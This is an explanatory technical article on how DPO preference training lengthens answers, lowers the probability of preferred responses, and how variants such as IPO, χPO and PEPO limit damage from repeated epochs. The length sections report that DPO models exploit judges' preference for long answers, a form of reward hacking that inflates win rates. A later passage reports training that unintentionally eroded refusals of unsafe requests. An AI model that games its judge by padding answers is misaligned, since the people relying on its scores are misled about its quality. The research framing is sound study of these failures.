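DPO often makes a model's answers longer. In one two-epoch experiment, answer length nearly doubled before the model had seen any pair twice, so repetition can't have caused that growth. Answers kept getting longer through the second epoch, but the experiment had no matching run on new pairs to show whether repetition contributed.

### Why length is easy to learn

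A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the same small change at every token has a larger total effect on a longer response. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The log-ratios become 10 and 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, although the model has learned nothing about why the chosen response was preferred. If the chosen response were the shorter one, the same change would raise the loss to 0.974. Raising every token's log-probability therefore reduces the loss across a dataset only when chosen responses tend to be longer.

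A model can produce a change of this kind by becoming less likely to stop. If it has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, its answers average about 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length but raises the log-probability of each token before the end by only 0.005. The log-probability of the 200-token response then rises by about 0.5 relative to that of the 100-token one, and the margin grows by 0.05, which barely affects the loss.

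*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is most sensitive to pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and so may learn length at the expense of preferences that matter more. Annotators' labels in the MultiPref dataset are consistent with this. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the judgments. Responses with Markdown formatting beat those without it about as often. When Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on these labels in *BA-DPO*, its answers grew by 96 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a change smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. The model seems to have picked up the preference for length more easily, though tokens and percentages aren't directly comparable.

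Length-normalized DPO removes the arithmetic advantage by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. In the example above, both responses would then score 0.05 and the margin would be zero. Curci and colleagues used this version partly because it reduces length bias. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it for an OLMo 2 model with β = 5. This β is far above the usual 0.1 and helps offset the much smaller averaged log-ratios. Normalization doesn't change the labels, so if annotators prefer longer answers, the model can still learn to write them.

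### Length grows during training, mostly early

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B for two epochs on Anthropic's comparisons with β = 0.1. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, reached its highest point. With further training, length and KL divergence rose steadily, but the win rate did not improve.

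They compared this run with one that added a length penalty. The penalty changes the loss to

loss = −log σ(margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where α sets its strength. With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the model learns less from that pair. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73.

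The penalized model's answers grew little, and its win rate improved throughout both epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, while its answers were almost half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Both runs used each pair twice, so repetition alone can't explain why the ordinary run stopped improving. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learned to exploit GPT-4's preference for long answers and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

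How much longer answers get depends on the data and the model. On MultiPref, answers became 33% longer for the half-billion-parameter model and 22% longer for an 8-billion-parameter one. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback for one epoch, its answers to MT-Bench questions grew by only 9%.

### Answers can become longer than those in the data

Park and colleagues found that DPO models wrote answers that were, on average, about twice as long as those in the dataset, with many well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Copying the preferred responses would not double the length, because they are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They average 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's data, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summarization data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

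In one conversation, a user planning to move house asked whether anyone could drive a rental truck. The SFT model replied "No." The DPO model wrote a rambling paragraph that suggested trying a gas station or buying a driver's manual, and ended with a remark about plastic packaging. The penalized model gave a two-sentence answer about licences and experience. The researchers selected their examples to favour the penalized model, so this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

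They also examined how implicit reward varied with length. On responses from the dataset, the relationship was weak or absent. On the DPO models' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis in their over-optimization study by fitting a simple regression for each model size and checkpoint:

log(p/q) = γ × length + error

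Here γ is the average increase in the log-ratio per token. The fit was much closer for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It was also closer under tighter KL budgets, which kept the model nearer its reference. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or little freedom to change relies more on simple features such as length.

This result is consistent with the finding that looser settings give longer answers, because the regression measures how closely the log-ratio follows length, not how long the answers are. A tightly constrained model might change very little, with most of that change related to length.

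Some of the correlation is also automatic. The log-ratio averaged over a model's own answers equals the KL divergence, which can't be negative. If it averages 0.03 per token, roughly the figure for the smaller MultiPref model, a 100-token answer will have a log-ratio of about 3 and a 200-token answer about 6, whether or not the model has learned to favour length. The lengths of the answers are therefore stronger evidence than the regression.

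When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization runs, win rates still fell once the model had moved far enough from its reference, so length isn't the only thing that can go wrong. They suggest that the penalty may have made over-optimization worse. At low KL divergence, the penalized model also had lower win rates than the ordinary one, although it did better after correction for length. So the steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw on Anthropic's data may not carry over to other tasks.

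### Does repeating the pairs add length?

The two-epoch run can't show whether repetition makes answers longer without a matching run on new pairs for comparison. Repetition didn't cause the early growth in length, but it could still contribute to growth later.

Theory doesn't clearly predict whether repetition makes answers longer. Suppose a model trained on MultiPref could only learn to give the longer response in each pair a fixed bonus. The longer response wins 73% of the time, so the best bonus would be a margin of about 1, and further passes over the same labels would not change it. The pairs in which the shorter response was chosen would keep a larger bonus from helping.

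The limit on the length bonus disappears if every chosen response is longer than its rejected counterpart, because a larger bonus then always lowers the loss. The limit also weakens once the model can recognize individual pairs. The model could memorize the pairs whose chosen response is shorter and keep its general preference for length, or it could memorize so many pairs that it no longer has to use length to distinguish chosen from rejected responses.

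Comparing training on 20,000 pairs used three times with training on 60,000 pairs used once could settle the question if the researchers also recorded answer length. They could also use a measure from Ferrara and colleagues, who compare ranking accuracy on held-out pairs whose two answers differ greatly in length with accuracy on the remaining pairs. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs with a large length difference, and the larger model was 9 points more accurate. If this gap grew faster when training on repeated pairs than on new ones, repetition would be strengthening the model's reliance on length.

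### How Olmo 3 controls length

Newer datasets still have length bias. Ettinger and colleagues found it in both kinds of preference data they used for Olmo 3's Instruct models. GPT judges tended to prefer longer responses, and in pairs that matched a large model against a small one, the large model wrote more. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response was longer by at least 538 tokens. With the ordinary DPO loss and the earlier change of 0.05 per token, that difference alone would give a margin of about 2.7.

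For the chat and multi-turn parts of the dataset, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. This made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on some benchmarks, particularly in mathematics, where writing out more steps can help. The developers accepted the lower scores because people almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal internal tests.

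The model that gave shorter answers was later the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, shorter answers made better use of that stage's 8,000-token response limit. Their results don't isolate the effect of repetition, but they show that a developer can limit length by changing the preference pairs instead of the number of epochs.

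### Could longer answers explain the gains from extra epochs?

A judge that favours long answers can make longer training look more useful than it is. In Ferrara and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter experiments, a reward model's scores followed answer length almost exactly. The SFT model averaged 310 tokens and scored 4.9, while the DPO model averaged 378 tokens and scored 6.5. The longer answers may also have been better, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the increase came from quality.

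AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate is designed to separate the effect of quality from that of length. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, then estimates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. In a simplified example where quality adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning and extra length adds 0.8, the raw win rate is 77% and the length-controlled rate is 60%. The correction can also remove some real quality, since a longer answer may win because it contains something useful.

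AlpacaEval 2's length correction can affect comparisons between datasets. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on pairs ranked by model size, and suggests that the correction explains why the GPT-4o-trained model did poorly on the benchmark.

Still, DPO's gains often survive the correction. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3% after DPO. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) took another approach and compared Tülu 2 models with reference answers of similar length. The gains from DPO shrank but did not disappear:

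| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched lengths | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 32% |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 21% |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 16% |

These figures compare models before and after DPO, so they are only a rough guide to later epochs. Zephyr's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 4.5 points between one epoch and three. If length accounted for the same share of this gain as it did in the Tülu 2 models, it would explain 0.7 to 1.5 points.

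Length could account for Zephyr's entire gain if GPT-4 preferred longer responses about as much as MultiPref's annotators did and Zephyr's answers grew enough. The gain is 0.45 in log-odds, less than half the advantage that longer responses had among those annotators. Phi-2's answers grew only modestly on the same dataset, which makes this explanation less likely, but Phi-2 trained for only one epoch. Knowing how long Zephyr's answers were after each epoch would considerably narrow the range of how much length could explain.

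Length is less likely to explain the small later gains that Castricato and colleagues measured, because a longer reply would have had more chances to mention the forbidden topic.

Judges that favour longer answers can also hide a decline in quality. If an extra epoch makes answers longer but worse, the two effects may cancel, leaving the raw win rate unchanged.

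## Does repetition make the preferred answers less probable?

Repetition can make preferred answers less probable, although their probability often starts falling before any pair repeats. It fell in single-epoch runs by Rafailov and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues. It is unclear from published experiments whether a second pass over the same pairs lowers it more than training on an equal number of new pairs would.

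The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less probable, because it depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 60. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −1 and −6, so the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the average token falls to about 90% of its earlier probability in the chosen response and 55% in the rejected one. The chosen response as a whole becomes about 22,000 times less probable.

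Researchers call a drop in the probability of preferred answers likelihood collapse or likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

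### Where the probability goes

When two responses lose probability, others must gain it, but a single long response has very little probability to lose. The cheerful gadget reply started at a log-probability of −80, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so the model would almost never have written it word for word. But the updates that lower its probability also affect many similar replies. If other cheerful requests for the order number become more likely, customers won't notice any harm. However, both replies in the pair ask for that number, so training makes the request more likely through one reply and less likely through the other. If the second effect is stronger, the assistant could become friendlier but stop asking for the information it needs.

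Razin and colleagues used one-token answers to make the shift easy to see. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. They first trained three models for one SFT epoch on the preferred tokens, then trained them with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token, before DPO and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
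|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | "Yes" and a variant of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah" and variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | "Maybe", "no", "never" and variants of "sure" |

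The size of the drop in a preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. In Llama, "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the tokens that replaced it differed only in capitalization or a leading space. "Sure" lost a smaller share, but some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

Earlier researchers had blamed the fall in the preferred answers' probability on limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues saw the same fall even when training on one example with one-token answers, and also in models that had not gone through SFT. Their runs repeated the same pair, so repeating a pair can be enough to make the probability collapse. They did no matching run on new prompts, so the experiment can't show whether repetition is worse than equally long training on new prompts.

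### Why similar responses fall together

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It also has a list for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means a higher probability. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

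In a made-up example, each token has a list of two numbers, (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the embedding in the direction (1, 2). A shift of (0.5, 1) leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2.5 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at 53%, 0.3% and 46%. "No" and "Never" are both negative answers, so subtracting one list from the other cancels most of what they share, and here the remainder points towards "Yes".

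For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses separately. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. In their theory, a higher score means stronger downward pressure on the chosen response's probability. On UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to the fall in that probability, while other measures of similarity did not.

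The word-count model that Fisch and colleagues analyse shows how shared words can have a related effect. Each word has a score, and an update raises it in proportion to how many more times the word appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary has ten equally likely words, the chosen response is "parcel arrives here tomorrow" and the rejected one is "parcel arrives here eventually". Only "tomorrow" gets an upward push, and only "eventually" gets a downward one. With β = 0.1:

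| Margin | Probability of the chosen response | Probability of "tomorrow" four times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 0.2 | 0.018% | 0.36% |
| 0.6 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 0.00002% | 81% |

The chosen response's probability rises at first because "tomorrow" becomes more likely, then falls because "tomorrow" takes probability from the three words that both responses share. Fisch and colleagues prove only that an upper limit on this probability falls with each update, so the early rise is consistent with their proof. They also show that the model comes to favour strings made only of the words that most distinguish the chosen response. The example exaggerates the danger, because a real language model takes account of context and can learn where "tomorrow" belongs.

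### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism comes from how a model divides probability among tokens. When training pushes one token down, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token's score increases the most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this result the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO lowers the probability of "all responses except the most confident one".

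A calculation for one token position shows why the rejected token's starting probability matters. Both columns apply a downward push of the same strength to the rejected token and leave out DPO's upward push on the chosen one:

| | Rejected token starts at 1% | Rejected token starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen token | 30% → 21% | 30% → 59% |
| Rejected token | 1% → 0.05% | 60% → 29% |
| An unrelated token | 60% → 75% | 1% → 1.1% |
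| All other tokens | 9% → 4% | 9% → 12% |

Reducing the probability of a likely token frees probability for the chosen one, but reducing that of an unlikely token frees almost none and makes the most likely token even more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns a low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

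DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. If both pushes acted on the same position and every token had an independent score, their side effects would cancel exactly and the chosen token would always gain. But two responses usually diverge after a few words, after which the pushes act in different contexts and shared parameters carry the side effects from one response to the other. The overlap between token lists instead explains Razin and colleagues' one-token collapses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect, and traces it to downward pushes that make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply.

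In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) focus on how fast the rejected response's probability falls. They calculate that the gradient with respect to this probability is p(chosen)/p(rejected) times as large as the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, the rejected response's gradient is 100 times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, training does more to suppress that response and less to raise the chosen one. The chosen response's probability may fall too, because the two responses share many tokens.

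This ratio overstates the imbalance because it is measured in raw probabilities. DPO's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the two responses are equal in size, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients for individual tokens are similar in size. A milder imbalance remains because the gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A chosen token at 90% therefore gets a ninth of the gradient that a rejected token at 10% gets.

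### Does another pass make the fall worse?

In Yan and colleagues' toy model, a small network selected among ten responses to each of four prompts. Chosen and rejected responses each started at a probability of 12%, and two other responses never appeared in the preference data. Over 2,000 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the unseen responses gained. The probability of chosen responses can therefore fall later in a run even if it rises in the early epochs.

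In ordinary DPO, developers train on each preference pair only a few times. Yan and colleagues suggest thinking of each response in the toy model as a token, since a real model trains on the same tokens many times even in one epoch. That comparison helps explain why the probability of chosen responses can fall during the first epoch, but it also makes the toy model a poor guide to how a second epoch over real pairs would affect them.

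The earlier idealized margin calculation roughly shows how the fall might slow. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability always falls by a fifth of the log-ratio gap, as in the opening example, where it fell by 10 while the gap grew to 50. If one pass brings the margin to 0.85, the log-probability falls by about 1.7. The fall then slows as the gradient weight shrinks but never stops, reaching a total of about 2.8 after two passes and 6 after ten.

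The share may not stay constant. Each pass makes the rejected responses less likely, so more of them become easy negatives and each push does more squeezing. But the pushes also get weaker, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. In a two-epoch run on mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues' model ranked every training pair correctly in the second epoch and its loss was very small, so most of the weights must have been small. They didn't report the probabilities of the chosen responses at the end of each epoch. There seems to be no published curve of these probabilities for a real language model alongside an equally long run on new pairs.

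### Is a lower probability bad for answers?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that we should expect some fall in the probability of the chosen responses. Developers often run SFT on these responses before DPO, so they resemble what the reference model already writes. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and DPO moves them to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. Any change in the model's probabilities lowers this average below zero, whether the answers get better or worse.

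The argument is only approximate, because chosen responses are not random samples. They are the better of two or more, and a model that shifts towards them can raise their average. Yan and colleagues' experiments with Baichuan2 models include examples of this. They trained for one epoch on 5,826 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, taking each side of the pair either from the larger Baichuan2 model or from elsewhere. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token:

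| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, 13B | Rejected, 13B | Chosen, 33B | Rejected, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The chosen solutions became less probable only when both the chosen and rejected solutions came from Baichuan2. When the rejected solutions came from Qwen instead, Baichuan2's chosen solutions became slightly more probable. This fits the explanation that the probabilities of similar responses fall together, although the two kinds of rejected solution also differed in quality and in how likely Baichuan2 was to write them.

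The setting in which chosen responses lost probability also produced the best answers. The share of solutions that earned full marks from GPT-4 rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model, while the other settings finished between 26.8% and 32.9%. The larger model's share rose from 44.5% to 47.5%, and no other setting did better. The smaller model improved even though the log probability of the chosen responses fell by 0.05 per token, which adds up to 15 over a 300-token solution, more than the loss of 10 in the opening example.

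In their summarization runs, Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the fall in the average implicit reward of held-out chosen responses. As the fall grew, win rates first rose and then dropped, as they had with growing KL divergence. They conclude that some loss of probability may be necessary for improvement. Their data can't establish that, because the updates that lower the probabilities also change the answers.

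Shi and colleagues also found that models wrote the best answers when they gave the chosen responses intermediate probability. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the win probabilities about a quarter better than a straight line did. Within each training method, models that gave the chosen responses lower probability wrote more varied text across prompts, while those that gave them higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions. A fall in this probability that helps with open-ended chat could therefore hurt a model that has to recall facts. Answer length had no clear relationship with the chosen responses' probability, so the fall isn't just a sign of longer answers.

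The downward push on rejected responses may be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and measures whether each moves the model towards good performance on tasks outside the training data. Early in training, the upward push helped and the downward push worked against it. Later, the upward push became the unhelpful one. The paper suggests that the downward push may help DPO generalize better than SFT. If so, preventing every fall in probability could remove part of DPO's benefit.

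### Telling a harmless fall from a harmful one

A fall in the chosen response's probability is harmless when the probability moves to answers that serve the user equally well, but you can't tell whether this has happened from the chosen response's probability alone. Shi and colleagues' two warning signs are more informative: falling entropy and a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. In their DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the probability of winning. Text kept getting more varied across prompts after that point, but the added variety included irrelevant or nonsensical words. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising and the top-ten total fell instead, so a developer would need to watch both. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training once entropy falls below a set threshold. On repeated data, a developer could check both signs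 during every pass.

Neither sign would necessarily reveal that a model has become confident in a fluent answer with the wrong meaning. Razin and colleagues produced this kind of failure by using DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The preferred responses were refusals, but probability moved from them to responses that complied. On SORRY-Bench, a test of unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the damage and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

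## Which changes to training make repetition safer?

Several changes to DPO limit the damage from extra passes over the data, but researchers have tested few of them by training for more than one epoch and judging the model's answers. The best evidence is for χPO and PEPO, two methods that make the model more cautious about responses the data covers poorly. Neither method's tests included an equally long run on new pairs, so they show how well each method tolerates longer training on the same data, but not how much of the harm came from repetition.

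### Finite targets for the margin

IPO, the alternative that Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (log-ratio gap − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. For the gadget pair, the model would reach it if the log-probability of the cheerful reply rose from −80 to −78 and that of the curt reply fell from −20 to −23. If the gap grows past 5, the gradient reverses and shrinks it, so further passes over the pair stop widening it.

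Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic loss but assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(margin) − ε log σ(−margin)

This is lowest when σ(margin) equals 1 − ε, so the target margin is ln((1 − ε)/ε). For one pair with β = 0.1, the targets are:

| Loss | Target margin | Target log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | Infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 |
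| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 5 |

A finite target for the gap can still be wrong. If people split 70–30 on the gadget pair, IPO's average loss over many people's labels is lowest at a gap of 2, but repeated training on one person's label moves the gap towards 5. Smoothing can also make the model underconfident. With ε = 0.3 and many labels that split 70–30, the model would learn a probability of 58% rather than 70%, because smoothing discounts labels that already reflect real disagreement.

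Hugging Face's software has a "robust" loss that corrects this kind of shrinkage when labels have been flipped at random. It also takes a label-smoothing setting, but it subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(margin) + ε log σ(−margin)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO's correction for flipped labels works on average over many independent labels. On a single repeated label, its loss has no minimum, so training can keep widening the margin. At a margin of 5 and an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.13, about 20 times DPO's. A developer who chose this loss to make repetition safer could therefore make memorization worse.

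Rafailov and colleagues tested IPO for only one epoch, and their tree experiment showed that a finite gap doesn't keep probability on the responses in the data. It's unclear how well label smoothing works over several epochs, though a related method has been tested for longer.

### Setting the target with calibration labels

LatentCP-DPO, Liu and colleagues' method, sets a different target for each pair. It splits the labelled pairs into a pilot set and a calibration set, and trains a pilot model on the pilot set with ordinary DPO. It then computes the pilot model's loss on each calibration label to find out how large the loss on a real label usually is.

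With 99 calibration pairs and an error rate γ of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest loss. If that loss is 1.0, the method treats a label on a new pair as plausible when the pilot model gives it a probability of at least e^−1, or 37%. When the pilot model splits a pair 55–45, both labels are plausible and the target margin is zero. When it splits a pair 80–20, only one label is plausible, and for positive margins in that direction the loss is

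loss = −log σ(margin) + (γ/α) × margin

α is the error rate the developer accepts for the estimated range of the reward difference. With α = 0.4, γ/α is 0.25 and the target is a 75% preference, or a margin of 1.10. For positive margins, this is algebraically the same as label smoothing with ε = γ/α, except that the calibration labels determine which pairs get a preference at all. If γ/α is one half or more, every target margin is zero.

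The final model trains on a third set of pairs without labels for them, so extra passes can't make it memorize individual people's choices on those pairs. Extra passes can still make it copy the pilot model's mistakes more closely.

In the noisy-label experiment, LatentCP-DPO's held-out loss stayed near 0.679 between epochs 4 and 8, only 0.014 below the loss from assigning 50% to every pair. The method kept overconfidence from growing, but the model learned little that carried over to new pairs.

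Its main language-model experiments lasted one epoch and used rankings of six responses. Pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Each run used 3,000 labelled prompts for the pilot model, 1,500 for calibration and another 3,000 unlabelled prompts for the final model, so the method needs more data and an extra training stage. The coverage guarantee requires the calibration pairs to resemble the later ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the method's caution can leave a bias that more unlabelled pairs won't remove, and in their synthetic experiments the error levelled off above zero.

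### Keeping the model near its reference

Raising β is the simplest way to keep the model closer to its reference. It adds no computation, but it limits useful changes along with harmful ones.

Another option is to add an SFT term, which rewards the model directly for making the chosen response probable:

loss = DPO loss − λ log p(chosen)

Hugging Face's software can combine the DPO and SFT losses with chosen weights. The SFT term becomes relatively stronger on later passes because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, DPO's upward push on the chosen response's log-probability falls from 0.05 at a margin of zero to 0.005 at a margin of 3. With an SFT weight of λ = 0.01, the SFT push stays at 0.01, so it goes from a fifth of DPO's push to about twice as much. This counters likelihood collapse, but many passes could also make the model memorize the chosen responses. The SFT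 term does not stop the rejected response's probability from falling towards zero, so the target margin remains infinite.

Huang and colleagues prove that a version of DPO with an SFT term can fail to match even an answer that the training data covers well. Earlier guarantees for this method assume that the set of possible models is convex, which isn't true of language models.

Their own method, χPO, changes how the loss measures movement away from the reference model. Where DPO uses log(p/q), χPO uses

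φ = p/q + log(p/q)

loss = −log σ(clip[β φ(chosen) − β φ(rejected)])

Clipping keeps the difference within fixed limits. Once a pair reaches the upper limit, its gradient is zero, so clipping also stops repeated passes from increasing the margin forever.

The p/q term is a penalty on making a rare response much more probable. Take β = 0.1 and suppose the estimated reward of one response is 1 higher than that of every other. Without clipping, the exact solutions give that response these probabilities:

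| Probability under the reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

χPO lets the model move almost completely to a common response but not to a rare one, whose estimated reward probably rests on few comparisons. If the rare response really is better, the same caution prevents most of the possible gain.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarization data with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained for one, two and four epochs with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to judge the final checkpoint's summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates and standard errors:

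| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

Raising β tenfold helped DPO a lot but didn't prevent a decline. χPO declined less, but it still lost 8 points between two and four epochs with β = 0.05.

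At the same β, χPO starts as if its β were twice as large as DPO's, because when p equals q, a small change in log-probability moves φ twice as much as it moves DPO's log-ratio. This can't explain all of χPO's advantage, since χPO with β = 0.005 beat DPO with β = 0.05 after both two and four epochs, even though its anchor was initially five times weaker.

Larger models may benefit less from χPO because they stayed closer to their reference models at the same β in the runs by Rafailov and colleagues.

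χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Barla and colleagues constructed a three-answer problem that breaks this assumption. The best answer made up 93% of the responses in the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference model. χPO treated its high estimated reward as unreliable and selected a worse answer, although the data contained plenty of evidence for the best one. Many public datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain responses from other models, so a developer using χPO on them loses the guarantee.

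β can also vary during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how slightly larger and smaller values would affect the model's separation of each pair. They do this by combining the next-token scores of the current and reference models, which DPO has to compute anyway. If a smaller value would separate the pair better, they use β/(1 + ε) for that pair, and if a larger value would, they use β/(1 − ε). The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

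This adds little computation, but β could drift a long way over many passes. With ε = 0.01, a hundred consecutive reductions would lower it from 0.1 to 0.037. Memorization could plausibly encourage this drift because the criterion rewards separating the recorded labels, so a developer who repeats data should log β as well as the loss.

### Favouring answers that separate models agree on

PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, divides the preference pairs into equal, non-overlapping subsets and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each. The loss is −log σ(margin + λ), where the small positive shift λ reduces the margin needed to fit a label. When the model generates an answer, PEPO favours text to which every adapter gives a reasonable probability. The developer doesn't need to know which model wrote the responses in the preference data.

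In the simplest token-level version, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each token and rescales the results to sum to one:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Adapter 2 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Lowest | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| After rescaling | 80% | 13% | 7% |

If Adapter 1 favours C only because it memorized a misleading label, Adapter 2, which never trained on that label, limits C's probability. This protection fails when all the subsets share the same error. If the annotators generally preferred longer answers, every adapter could learn that preference, and their agreement would then reinforce it.

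Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with χPO and DPO plus an SFT term on UltraFeedback. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model, each at the method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO's lead over χPO is about 2.5 standard errors on each model if the errors are independent. The standard errors measure variation between prompts but not between training runs. UltraFeedback also suits PEPO, because χPO's main assumption doesn't hold for that dataset.

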